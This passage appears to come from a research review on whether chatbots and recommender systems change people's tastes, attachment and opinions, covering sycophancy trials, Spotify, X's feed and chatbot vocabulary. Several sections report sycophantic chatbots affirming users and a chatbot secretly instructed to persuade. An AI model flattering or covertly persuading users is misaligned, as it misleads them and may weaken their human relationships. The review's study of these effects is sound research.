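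Steering changed the model's sycophancy, its tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as well as its warmth. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37 percent at λ = −1.5 to 89 percent at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. People who seemed to respond to warmth may partly have been responding to agreement.

### Wanting the AI more while liking it less

Every Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Kirk and colleagues call this separation distress and use it as their main measure of wanting. It averaged 6 points higher with the friendlier models. Across all models it rose by 1.9 points a week. It rose faster with the friendlier models, even as they became less engaging.

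This is the pattern theories of addiction lead one to look for, but the measure is weak. The cocaine users in Robinson and Berridge's account acted on their wanting, whereas these participants only reported a feeling. Most of the rise came in the final week, when the conversations were about to end for good. Participants were also losing a paid daily routine, and people can be sad about losing a routine without craving more of it.

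Another result is harder to attribute to the last week. At the end of the trial, people who had used the friendlier models rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship 5.8 points higher than people who had used the cooler ones, after adjustment for their answers at the start. Emotional conversations raised it by 7.5 points compared with political ones, so the topic mattered at least as much as the model's manner. The question was about AI companionship in general, so the effect had spread beyond the chatbot they had used.

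Kirk and colleagues also estimated trends for each person. Liking and wanting both rose in 45.2 percent of participants and both fell in 18.1 percent. Another 13.8 percent came to like the AI more without wanting it more. The remaining 23.0 percent wanted it more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers describe as a signal of dependency.

That last figure is lower than would be expected if the two trends were unrelated. Wanting rose in 68.2 percent of participants and liking fell in 41.1 percent, so about 28 percent would show both by chance (0.682 × 0.411). This suggests that liking and wanting tended to move together rather than separate. The researchers also sorted people only by the direction of their trends, so someone whose enjoyment fell very slightly counted the same as someone who had come to dislike the chatbot.

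The randomised comparison is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a friendlier model instead of a cooler one, about one more showed the dependency pattern. Discussing emotional matters with the friendlier model, rather than politics with a cooler one, led to one extra case for every 11 people. The effect of friendliness alone is small, and it only just reached statistical significance in a one-sided test, which looked only for an increase.

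One measure went beyond self-report. On the last day, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so staying took up participants' own time, and 44 percent stayed. They had reported much more separation distress than those who left (65.6 against 35.9), which suggests that the Friday question measured something real. But overall, the friendlier models did not clearly produce more goodbyes than the cooler ones, because people often said goodbye to the coldest version too.

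The attachment brought no measurable benefit. Straight after a conversation, friendlier models lifted people's mood slightly more, but this advantage shrank over the month. By the end, friendliness had made no difference to participants' emotional or social health.

### One conversation compared with twenty

To find out what effect repetition had, Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial with 1,506 other people from the same pool, who talked to the AI in one session and answered further questions a month later. The researchers randomised the AI's friendliness within each trial but did not randomly assign people to the two trials.

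Comparisons between the two groups therefore need caution. Roughly 44 percent of people said goodbye after a month, compared with 28 percent after one session, so the odds were about twice as high. Repetition may have made people more attached. But people who sign up for a month of daily conversations may differ from those who sign up for a single session, and anyone who has spent a month on a task has more reason to mark its end.

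It is safer to compare the effects of friendliness within each trial. After a month of daily use, friendliness raised the desire for future companionship by 5.8 points. After one session, the effect was 1.3 points and could easily have been due to chance. Friendliness similarly raised belief that AI systems are truly conscious by 4.9 points after repeated use and 0.9 points after a single session.

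Even this comparison mixes repetition with delay. The daily users answered straight after their last conversation, while the others had gone a month without talking to the AI. Any effect of a single session might have worn off by then. The effect of twenty sessions might wear off too, but Kirk and colleagues did not test the daily users again after a break. They showed that a month of conversation changes what people say they want at the end of the month, but not that it shifts their preferences.

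### Confiding in AI instead of people

In the short experiments by Shi and colleagues, participants recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then assigned partners largely at random, so many participants did not get the one they wanted. After five minutes of text chat, participants chose which kind of partner they would want for discussing their next significant emotional experience. Among those who had talked to an AI, 70.1 percent chose AI, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a human.

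Most of the gap of almost 25 points came from a shift away from AI among people who talked to a human. Before the conversation, 67.7 percent of those assigned to talk to an AI preferred an AI, as did 62.2 percent of those assigned to talk to a human. Talking to an AI raised that preference by about 2 points, while talking to a human lowered it by about 17. These changes are approximate because the wording of the question changed slightly. They suggest that the experiments mainly showed that a short talk with a stranger can make people more willing to talk to strangers.

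Learning about quality explains this better than mere exposure does. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to a stranger found the experience 1.2 points less judgmental than they had expected, and people who talked to an AI found it 1.1 points more supportive than expected, whichever partner they had wanted. But those who wanted a human and got one received 0.7 points less emotional support than they had hoped for, and five minutes of contact alone should not cause disappointment.

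People's choices also did not always match their enjoyment. AI conversations were clearly more enjoyable than human ones only for people who had wanted an AI. People who had wanted a human but got an AI did not enjoy the conversation significantly more than people who talked to a human. They were still more likely to choose AI next time than people who had wanted a human and got one. They may have concluded that AI was good at this without having enjoyed the conversation more.

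The human comparison was weak because the listeners were other participants, who wrote about 15 words per message, while the AI wrote 57. A close friend or a therapist might have done better. Assignment was also not perfectly random, since the software moved people to the AI if it could not find them a human partner within three minutes.

The 28-day trial avoids some of these problems, because its question about whom people would choose for personal issues did not describe the human as a stranger. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had already reported other results from the same trial. Participants used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day. They could choose both AI and a human for personal issues. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent. The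 changes depended on what participants had talked about with ChatGPT.

| Daily topic | Chose AI, before and after | Chose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The trial had no group that stayed away from AI, so the overall rise could partly reflect other events that month, such as news about chatbots. Such events can't easily explain the differences between topics, since every group lived through the same period. The amount of contact can't explain them either, because the personal group spent 5.1 minutes a day with ChatGPT and the non-personal group 4.9.

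These results count against the simplest version of mere exposure, in which any contact with a chatbot makes people want to use it more for everything. People who discussed how history shaped technology did not become more eager to confide in AI, just as children who learned to eat one vegetable did not start eating others. The change may still come partly from getting used to confiding in a machine and partly from discovering that it responds well. Preference for AI rose more among people whose chatbot validated their feelings more often, but this is only a correlation, and people who open up more also give a chatbot more feelings to validate.

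Another problem is attrition. Shi and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people but analysed only 981, after excluding those who missed surveys or conversations. At the start, the share of people who would choose AI was already 11 percentage points higher in the personal group than in the non-personal group, a larger difference than random assignment usually produces in groups of this size. People who disliked telling a chatbot about their lives may have been more likely to quit if they were in the personal group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for starting preferences, but adjustment cannot recover the answers of people who left.

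Fang and colleagues' trial shows less sign of growing attachment than Kirk and colleagues' trial. Emotional dependence on the chatbot averaged only 1.45 on a five-point scale after the first week, and they report no comparable rise afterwards. They could have missed an early rise because the first measurement came at the end of week one, as *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) notes. Heavier users ended up lonelier and more dependent, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than resulted from it.

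### When AI becomes the standard of comparison

Ibrahim and colleagues studied how conversations with a chatbot affect people's opinion of human company. They wrote different instructions for GPT-4o to make it sycophantic (affirming the user's views), neutral or challenging. A second step removed any affirming language from the neutral version. Participants brought personal dilemmas, often about something that might be unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

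Over the three weeks, the sycophantic group rated its satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation (d = 0.20). A randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group about 56 times in 100. The sycophantic group did not spend less time with other people.

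This result fits well with a change in people's standard of comparison. The neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points, while in the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points. The sycophantic group did not feel significantly less understood by other people than the neutral group did, so the gap was apparently narrower mainly because they felt better understood by the AI. The narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41 percent of the difference in satisfaction.

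That analysis can't prove the mechanism, since the researchers randomised the AI's behaviour and not how understood people felt. Another explanation is that participants who discussed a quarrel with a flattering AI came away thinking worse of the other person. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this with 1,099 more people and found no increase in blame, though they tested only one conversation. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, outside the trial's main hypotheses, so the result needs repeating. Because the trial used neutral AI as the comparison, it shows the effect of the AI's agreement, not the effect of using AI at all.

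A related experiment suggests that standards can begin to change after a single conversation. In it, 592 people had one conversation about a personal situation, then predicted how talking about it with a friend, relative or partner would go. Those who had used the sycophantic AI expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (d = 0.26).

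Participants generally preferred advice from people to advice from AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one. This difference also appeared early and then persisted, as would be expected if people quickly learned what the AI offered. Mere exposure should have made the difference grow over the 12 conversations.

Agreement may also keep its appeal better than friendliness. Users of the sycophantic AI consistently found their conversations more helpful and felt better after them, and they felt increasingly understood by it over the three weeks. In Kirk and colleagues' study, by contrast, perceived understanding fell by 1.7 points a week on a 100-point scale. Half of the participants in that study discussed politics, and the researchers asked about understanding weekly instead of after each conversation, but neither difference clearly explains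 the contrast.

When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles, 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic AI. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Participants had only three exchanges with each style, so their choices again reflect first impressions. It would be useful to know how many of them would make the same choice after three weeks.

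### Growing closer in five days

Each day, Akbulut and colleagues showed participants seven pictures of two circles, each with more overlap than the last, and asked them to pick the one that best showed their relationship with the chatbot. Closeness rose by 0.15 steps per session, or about 0.6 over the five days. Ratings of competence and usefulness also rose. Participants found their conversations increasingly deep and became more willing to act on the chatbot's advice.

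Repetition explains these increases better than personalisation does, but in this trial repetition meant discussing one's relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. Participants may have found the chatbot more useful because they had learned how to get good advice from it, and revealing personal things can itself create a feeling of closeness. Mere exposure may also have contributed, but the trial doesn't separate its effect from the other two.

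Timing may help to explain why closeness grew in Akbulut and colleagues' trial while feelings of connection and understanding declined in Kirk and colleagues' trial. Akbulut and colleagues' trial was over within a week, and Kirk and colleagues first asked about those feelings at the end of the first week. Closeness could rise for a few days and then fall. But the sense of understanding grew in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, which doesn't fit this explanation neatly, so how these feelings change may also depend on the chatbot.

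After the five days, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for personal advice than asking friends or experts. Two of the three groups had also become less comfortable asking people. The exception was the group whose chatbot had information from a survey they had filled in beforehand. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that such a chatbot seems more like a machine and so makes a poorer substitute for a person. But the study had no comparison group without AI, so it is unclear why comfort with people fell. Participants had spent the week discussing old hurts, draining relationships and difficult conversations, which might itself have made them less comfortable asking a friend for advice.

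### Trials that take AI away

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports a trial in which 306 people gave up AI for two weeks and 319 gave it up for one day. Loneliness fell more in the two-week group, and social interaction increased. Satisfaction with social interactions also rose, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). If AI conversation raises the standard by which people judge each other, giving it up should lower that standard again and make them more satisfied with each other's company. The satisfaction result weakly supports this. But participants knew they had given up AI and may have expected to benefit, or they may simply have had more time for other people.

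By contrast, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a six-week intervention that reduced loneliness compared with no intervention and made participants feel more connected to their university. But loneliness and satisfaction are indirect evidence about preferences. In a more direct test, people would confide in an AI for a month, go without it for another month, and then say whom they would rather talk to.

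## Evidence from systems in everyday use

A company that runs a recommender system can observe millions of people for years, which no trial can match. But its logs record choices from a selection that the company keeps changing. Suppose a music service includes 10 jazz tracks among the 100 it offers a listener each week, and the listener finishes half of the jazz tracks. If the service raises the number to 20 and the listener still finishes half, jazz listening doubles even though the listener likes jazz no more than before.

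The share of tracks finished is a better guide than the total, but it can mislead too. It may rise because the service has got better at finding jazz the listener already enjoyed, or fall because the service has run out of good tracks.

People also change their behaviour to steer the system. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player and gave 750 people different accounts of how its algorithm learned their tastes. Those told that it mainly tracked likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that it mainly tracked listening time. Nearly half said they did similar things on real platforms, and some ignored content they enjoyed to avoid getting too much of it, so clicks can fall without any change in liking.

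One way around the problem of the changing menu is to look at what people play without a recommendation. *Follow the guides* (Villermet, Poiroux and colleagues, 2021) did this with the 2019 listening histories of 8,639 paying subscribers to the French music service Deezer. The largest group, 62 percent of the subscribers, typically chose 94 percent of their plays themselves, through searches, favourites and their own playlists. The 11 percent who relied most on algorithms typically got 58 percent of their plays that way. A rough calculation from the typical member of each group suggests that algorithms chose about one play in eight across all the subscribers. Habits may have changed since 2019, but these figures suggest that AI systems controlled much of the listening of only a minority of these subscribers.

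Recommendations can influence self-chosen plays too. A listener can save a song after an algorithm has introduced it, and every later play counts as the listener's own choice. To detect this influence, researchers have to vary the recommendations at random and see what people choose elsewhere.

### Podcasts on Spotify

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on Spotify. For two weeks in spring 2019, Spotify put a shelf of ten podcasts near the top of the home screen for 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. About half saw podcasts that a model had picked based on their music listening. The others saw the podcasts most popular with people of their age group, gender and country. Personalisation raised podcast streams by 28.9 percent, from a low base of about 77 streams per 1,000 people to about 99.

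The researchers measured the variety of each person's listening with Shannon entropy,

*H* = −Σ *s*ₖ ln *s*ₖ,

where *s*ₖ is the share of the person's streams in category *k*. Entropy is 0 for someone who plays only comedy and 0.69 for someone who divides their streams equally between comedy and news. Among people who played at least one podcast, it was 11.5 percent lower in the personalised group. Personalisation also changed who listened at all, which complicates the comparison, but a separate estimate for people who would have listened anyway showed a fall too. At the same time, listeners became less like one another.

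The personalised shelf may have offered each person less variety, so less varied listening doesn't show that their taste narrowed. Listening in the rest of the app is more informative because the experiment changed nothing there. In those sections, the personalised group streamed 10.5 percent more podcasts, and the entropy of its streams was 3.3 percent lower. Holtz and colleagues take this as a sign that recommendations could affect preferences. But someone who found a podcast on the shelf and followed it would probably open the next episode from their library, which would raise streams outside the home screen without any change in taste.

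Holtz and colleagues followed both groups for two and a half months after the experiment and found that the effects quickly shrank or disappeared, on the home screen and elsewhere. They conclude that a short period of personalised recommendations doesn't change what people seek out later. But the exposure was very short, because the shelf vanished as soon as a person played or followed any podcast. Spotify also gave everyone the personalised version in late May, which would have brought the two groups closer together, though that can't explain a decline that began soon after the experiment ended in early May.

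Recommendations do not always reduce variety. Holtz and colleagues mention an experiment on a news website in which personalisation narrowed people's reading, even in sections that were the same for everyone. But in another experiment, on sales, recommendations either increased the variety of each customer's choices or left it unchanged.

### Films people saw mentioned and films a system recommended

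A recommendation makes people aware of something and also implies that they will like it. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) separated these two effects on MovieLens, a non-commercial website where people rate films and get suggestions. For each of about 1,000 users, they took the 750 films with the highest predicted ratings and randomly divided them into three sets. The site could recommend films from the first set. It showed films from the second only in a survey, which gave the title and poster and asked how good the user expected the film to be. It did neither with films from the third.

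Over six months, users watched about 1.2 percent of the films in the untouched set. Including a film in the survey added 0.2 percentage points, and recommending it added another 1.8. The survey's effect was 1.1 points when the researchers counted any new rating as a viewing, perhaps because seeing a title reminded people to rate a film they had watched long ago.

Recommendations apparently worked largely by informing people. Users were 4.5 points more likely to open a film's details page if the site had recommended it, but the survey made no difference. When users were unsure how good a film would be, a recommendation also moved their expectations towards the site's prediction. Someone who watches a film after learning that it suits them is better informed, but their taste hasn't changed.

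Watching a film also seemed to change what people expected of similar films, but getting a recommendation for it did not. This resembles the difference between tasting a fruit and looking at it. It could also make a change in taste look larger in a viewing log than it is. If a good western leads someone to expect other westerns to be better, they will watch more of them, and the log will look the same as if they had grown fonder of the genre.

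The MovieLens study did not test the mere exposure effect as psychologists define it, because users saw a film's poster a few times at most and never saw the film itself. The users were also enthusiasts who had each rated more than 100 films, so they may have been easier or harder to persuade than the average viewer.

Learning can also explain part of the result of the electronic music study. Among the people who heard twenty genres, the share who disagreed that electronic music uses mostly acoustic instruments fell from 79 percent to about half, and remained at that level a month after the mixes stopped. The share hardly changed in the trance group. Porcaro and colleagues assigned people to the groups at random, so the difference is good evidence that the varied mixes lastingly changed what people believed about the genre. The evidence that people became more open to hearing it in the long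 term is much weaker.

### Switching a feed's algorithm on and off

Several experiments on social media feeds have measured political opinions rather than taste. Political posts give people facts and arguments, so a change of opinion is not a mere exposure effect. But these experiments can show whether a change lasts after the system that caused it is removed.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, that ran for about seven weeks in 2023. The researchers randomly assigned each person either to the algorithmic feed, which adds posts from accounts the person doesn't follow, or to a chronological feed of followed accounts. Before the experiment, 76 percent had used the algorithmic feed and 24 percent the chronological one, so the researchers could estimate the effects of both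 switching the algorithm off for the first group and switching it on for the second. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Share of followed accounts belonging to conservative activists | +0.18 | −0.01 |

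Switching the algorithm on made people's opinions more conservative, but switching it off did not make them less conservative. The shift was small, at 0.12 standard deviations. At that size, a random person who switched to the algorithm would hold more conservative views than a random person who stayed on the chronological feed about 53 times in 100.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts from conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. Posts from those activists then appeared in the chronological feed as well, where the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithmic feed. If this explanation is right, the opinions may last partly because the exposure continues, as a taste for less salty food lasts on a low-salt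 diet, though users helped to choose what they kept seeing.

The experiment doesn't show that the change was irreversible for anyone, because nobody switched the algorithm on and then off again. The estimates for switching it on and switching it off come from different people. Those who started on the chronological feed had deliberately left X's default, and they were slightly older and more likely to have gone to college. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but people who choose their own feed may differ in ways the researchers did not measure, such as a desire for control. Those who started on the algorithmic feed may have used it for years, and seven weeks could be too short to undo its effects.

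Earlier experiments that found no effect may have missed one. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review, describes experiments on Facebook and Instagram, published in 2023. One reduced the posts people saw from like-minded sources, and another reduced reshared posts. Neither change made people's attitudes less polarised. But Gauthier and colleagues point out that removing an algorithm can have no effect even if introducing it had one. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) notes that a user's outcome also depends on what other users see. A person with an altered feed still reads and talks to people whose feeds are unchanged, which can hide part of the effect.

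Some changes to a feed do affect users. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports an experiment in which algorithms designed mostly to reduce polarisation reordered the feeds of 9,386 social media users in 2024. Polarisation fell, and the reordering also significantly affected how positive people's experiences were and how long they stayed active. The content a new algorithm shows may therefore matter more than whether it replaces an old one.

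The effects of chatbot persuasion can fade once the persuasion stops. In a pilot experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), secretly instructing a chatbot to defend social media moved users' attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, compared with instructing it to be balanced. Nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, the difference was 0.03 and no longer statistically significant.

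### Chatbot words in unscripted speech

AI systems may also change how people talk. Writing is poor evidence of this because the writer may have pasted in a chatbot's text, so researchers have studied conversation instead.

*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), later extended with podcasts up to April 2026, analysed 824,634 episodes of largely unscripted talk. For each word that ChatGPT favours, the researchers built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words whose frequency had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They estimated ChatGPT's effect from the gap between the word and its control after the release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in 44 percent more science and technology episodes than its control predicted. Of the 36 words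 ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so, and 8 became less common. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a false, earlier release date, they found no such rise.

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a similar but less uniform pattern in 22 million words from 17 podcasts. Fourteen of 20 chatbot-favoured words became more common, and the weighted average rise was about 23 percent. Their synonyms hardly changed in frequency overall. But the chatbot favourites "crucial" and "realm" became significantly less common. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the change.

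Yakura and colleagues tested the cause directly with 496 people, who played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers randomly chose one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", for the chatbot to use consistently. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word in 58 percent of cases and the alternative in 23 percent. Only 15 participants had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

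Using a word is weak evidence of liking it. People reuse words that come to mind easily, and they can pick up a colleague's catchphrase while finding it irritating. The closest measure of preference was a final choice between the two words, in which participants picked the chatbot's word 63 percent of the time. In their earlier spoken descriptions, the chatbot's word made up roughly 70 percent of the uses of either word. The comparison is loose because participants could say both words or neither when speaking, but it suggests that speech habits shifted at least as much as preferences did. Even the final choice may reflect which word came to mind first, and it took place only minutes after the game.

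The later history of "delve" supports the distinction between habit and liking. Its use in podcasts peaked around mid-2024 and then dropped. In a sample of all kinds of podcasts, it ended up 35 percent below its control, with a plausible range of 7 to 57 percent. By then the word had become a well-known sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. Reduced exposure alone should have returned it to its ordinary level, so the further fall suggests people were avoiding it. Other words, including "boast" and "meticulous", stayed more common, perhaps because fewer listeners associate them with AI.

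Researchers could test liking more directly by asking people, before and after a month of chatbot use, to rate pairs of sentences that differ by one word. If people came to prefer the sentence with "meticulous" without recognising the word as typical of chatbots, that would be much better evidence of an acquired taste in prose.

### How much AI-made work people actually consume

AI-made music can reshape listeners' tastes only if they hear it. In July 2026, PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket* reported that Deezer was receiving about 90,000 fully AI-made tracks a day, more than half of all new uploads on the busiest days in June, but that these tracks accounted for only 1 to 3 percent of streams. In 2025, up to 85 percent of the streams of such tracks were fake plays generated to collect royalties. If the same proportion applied in 2026, genuine listening to these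 tracks could be as low as 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams.

Low listening to AI music on Deezer doesn't show that listeners reject it, because Deezer chooses which tracks to recommend. Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that the company has excluded more than 42 million AI-made tracks from its recommendations. A service that promoted them would presumably record far more listening, even if no one's taste had changed.

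A small share of plays can still reach many people. In a later announcement for Deezer, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (2026), Wendel reports that 74 percent of streaming users believe their playlists contain no fully AI-made music, while company data show that 57 percent have some. The two figures seem to come from different groups. If they described the same group, at least 31 percent would have AI-made music in their playlists without knowing it. All these numbers come from Deezer, which uses its own detector and advertises its strict policy on AI music, so outside confirmation would be useful.

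There seem to be no comparable figures for images or web text that separate what AI systems supply from what people look at. Text is especially hard to count because, as Anderson and colleagues note, it is often no longer clear whether a person wrote it.

For now, a typical Deezer listener probably hears too little AI-made music for it to have much effect on taste. An algorithm that chooses among human recordings probably affects taste more. Chatbots may be different, because their users choose to read a lot of AI-made text.

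### Small effects and missing effects

None of these experiments found large changes that persisted without the platform, the kind implied by claims that platforms rewrite people's tastes. The podcast effects faded, the shift in political opinions on X was small, and the clearest lasting change in the music study was in what people knew about a genre.

The findings of no effect vary in how much they rule out. The estimate for partisanship on X is precise enough to exclude all but a very small change over seven weeks. The electronic music study was small and could have missed a modest, lasting rise in openness.

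Most of these experiments also compared one selection of content with another. The Spotify comparison group still saw a shelf of popular podcasts, and X users on the chronological feed still saw posts from accounts that an algorithm might have suggested earlier. Such comparisons can't reveal an effect that both selections share. The experiments lasted two weeks to six months, while many people have used recommender systems since childhood.

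Platforms could run a better test by withholding recommendations from some new users for a year, then offering all users the same unfamiliar songs in random order. If the users who had received recommendations liked different songs from those who hadn't, the selection of songs could not explain the difference, because both groups would have been offered the same ones. Spotify already keeps some users out of experiments on its home screen for long periods.

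## How fast preferences could move: models and estimates

The experiments on deployed systems found changes in taste too small or too brief for their speed to be measured. Any estimate of speed therefore has to rely on rates from laboratory experiments, feeding trials and chatbot trials, and on assumptions about how those rates apply to a service someone uses for years.

### Measured rates

Salt preference is the adult taste whose rate of change has been measured best. In *Effect of dietary sodium restriction on taste responses to sodium chloride* (1986), a year-long trial, adults on a low-sodium diet periodically salted cream soup to taste. The concentration they chose fell from 0.72 percent to 0.33 percent by week 24. They added about as much salt at week 13 as at weeks 24 and 52, so most of the change had happened within three months. In an earlier five-month trial, *Long-term reduction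 in dietary sodium alters the taste of salt* (1982), participants who cut their sodium came to prefer less salt in both soup and crackers, while a control group did not.

The table sets salt beside the other changes that researchers have timed.

| Preference | Contact | Size of change | How long it lasted | Spread to other things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense words, characters and faces | 25 exposures in one session | About 1 point on a seven-point scale | Usually tested within minutes | To similar items, and sometimes to unrelated ones |
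| An unfamiliar vegetable | 7 snacks in 3 to 12 weeks | 31 to 60 g more eaten, against 22 g more without the snacks | Six months in some trials, less in others | Little or none |
| Saltiness | About 3 months on a low-sodium diet | Preferred salt in soup fell by about half | For a year on the diet; unknown afterwards | Soup and crackers both changed |
| Sweetness | 6 months of more or less sweet food | None detected | – | – |
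| Friendliness in a chatbot | 20 conversations in four weeks | Friendlier versions' lead fell from 11 to 4 points out of 100 | Not tested after a break | Friendlier versions raised interest in AI companionship generally |

The units of exposure are hard to compare. A laboratory exposure may last two seconds and a chatbot session ten minutes, while a day on a diet includes several meals. Speeds can also differ within a single trial. Kirk and colleagues found that people's view of their chatbot as more like a tool or a friend formed within the first week and did not change after that. Comfort with sharing personal thoughts moved more slowly. People who discussed emotional topics scored 4 points higher on this measure than those who discussed politics after one week, and 9 points higher after four.

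Short trials may also make change look easier than it is in daily life. The review *To Taste or Not to Taste* describes American preschools that added selected fruits and vegetables to their menus twice a week for eight months. The children became more willing to try three of the nine foods than children at a comparison centre, but they liked none of the vegetables significantly more. In a British trial from the same review, children ate mooli, a kind of daikon, every week for ten weeks. They came to eat more of it, and the increase lasted at weeks 24 and 36.

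### A model of taste that follows what people see

Curmei and colleagues represent a person's taste as a list of numbers, π, and each item as another list, *v*, with one number per feature. To predict the person's rating of an item, they multiply the two lists feature by feature, add up the results and include some random noise. In their rule for mere exposure, each item moves the person's taste a fraction γ of the way towards itself:

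πₜ₊₁ = πₜ + γ(*v*ₜ − πₜ).

Suppose the two features are how electronic a track is and how prominent the singing is. A listener whose taste is (0.2, 0.8) hears an instrumental electronic track at (1, 0). If γ is 0.1, their taste moves to (0.28, 0.72), and the track's predicted rating rises from 0.2 to 0.28. A second hearing adds a little less, because their taste is already closer to the track.

In the long run, the user's taste depends on how the system picks items. In simulations with γ = 0.1, a system that always picked the item with the highest predicted rating brought the user's taste to a single item and kept it there. When the system picked at random, the user's taste hovered around the catalogue average. When it favoured highly rated items but sometimes picked others, the user's taste kept wandering through the catalogue.

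The second rule covers operant conditioning, in which good or bad results make a behaviour more or less likely. The simulated user compares each item with an average of past ratings, weighted towards recent ones. A pleasant surprise moves taste towards the item, a disappointment moves it towards the item's opposite, and a bigger surprise moves it further. (The printed formula gives surprise the opposite sign, but the intention is clear from the text.) When the system always served the user's favourite, interest rose until expectations rose to match. A slight disappointment then started a decline to almost no interest in anything, after which the cycle could begin again. Curmei and colleagues know of no such cycle in psychological research, which is a reason to doubt this version of the rule.

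The third rule, for hedonic adaptation, moves taste a fixed fraction of the way back to a personal baseline in every round, whatever the system shows. This limits how far exposure can move taste. If γ is 0.1 for exposure and 0.01 for the return to baseline, the taste of a person who only ever sees one item eventually settles 91 percent of the way from the baseline to that item. If the two fractions are equal, it settles halfway.

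Curmei and colleagues chose γ = 0.1 for illustration and did not fit it to data from real users. Their equation describes the shape of the change, but experiments are needed to estimate its speed.

### How many exposures it would take

After *n* exposures to the same thing, a fraction 1 − (1 − γ)ⁿ of the gap has closed. Liking in laboratory experiments typically peaks after 10 to 20 exposures, so suppose that 15 exposures close 90 percent of the gap. Then (1 − γ)¹⁵ = 0.1, and γ is about 0.14. At that rate, half the gap closes in 4 to 5 exposures and 78 percent in 10. If closing 90 percent took 10 exposures, γ would be 0.21, and if it took 20, γ would be 0.11.

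We can roughly check the figure of 0.14 against the product-design experiment that Curmei and colleagues describe. If its gain of 0.2 points per exposure closes 14 percent of the gap, the whole gap is about 1.4 points, not far from the one point that Zajonc's participants gained from 25 exposures. The figure therefore seems reasonable for simple, unfamiliar pictures in a laboratory.

The laboratory rate is much too high for salt. If 90 percent of the shift in salt preference took 13 weeks, γ was about 0.025 per day, or 0.008 per meal at three meals a day. As a share of the total change, one meal moved taste about a seventeenth as far as one laboratory exposure.

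A real feed mixes different things. Let 0 stand for a taste for human-made work and 1 for a taste for a recognisable AI style, and let *s* be the share of AI-made items among everything a person sees. Someone who starts at 0 will on average have reached

*s*(1 − (1 − γ)ⁿ)

after *n* items of both kinds. The second factor approaches 1 as *n* grows, so taste settles at *s*, the average of what the person sees. The share fixes the endpoint, while γ and the number of exposures fix only the speed. If a fifth of the items are AI-made and γ is 0.14, taste reaches 0.11 after five items and 0.18 after 15, and then stays near 0.2.

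The share therefore matters more than the speed over any long period. AI-made tracks account for no more than 3 percent of Deezer's streams, so even under this generous model the average listener there would move at most 3 percent of the way towards an AI style. Someone who gets a third of their reading from a chatbot would move a third of the way towards its prose.

### Why real tastes should move more slowly

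A γ of 0.14 makes taste change implausibly fast when applied to a real feed. Someone who hears 50 songs a day would complete 90 percent of the change within the first 15, and only 1 percent of their earlier taste would be left after 30. This happens because a constant γ makes old exposures fade at the same rate however many there have been.

Taste could instead be a simple average of everything a person has ever encountered. A listener who has heard 1,000 tracks of one genre and then hears 15 of another would move 1.5 percent of the way toward the new genre, and would need to hear 1,000 new tracks to get halfway. The same 15 tracks could therefore move the listener either 90 percent of the way or 1.5 percent, depending on how long old exposures count. Experiments with nonsense words can't show which figure is closer to the truth, because the participants had never encountered those words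 before.

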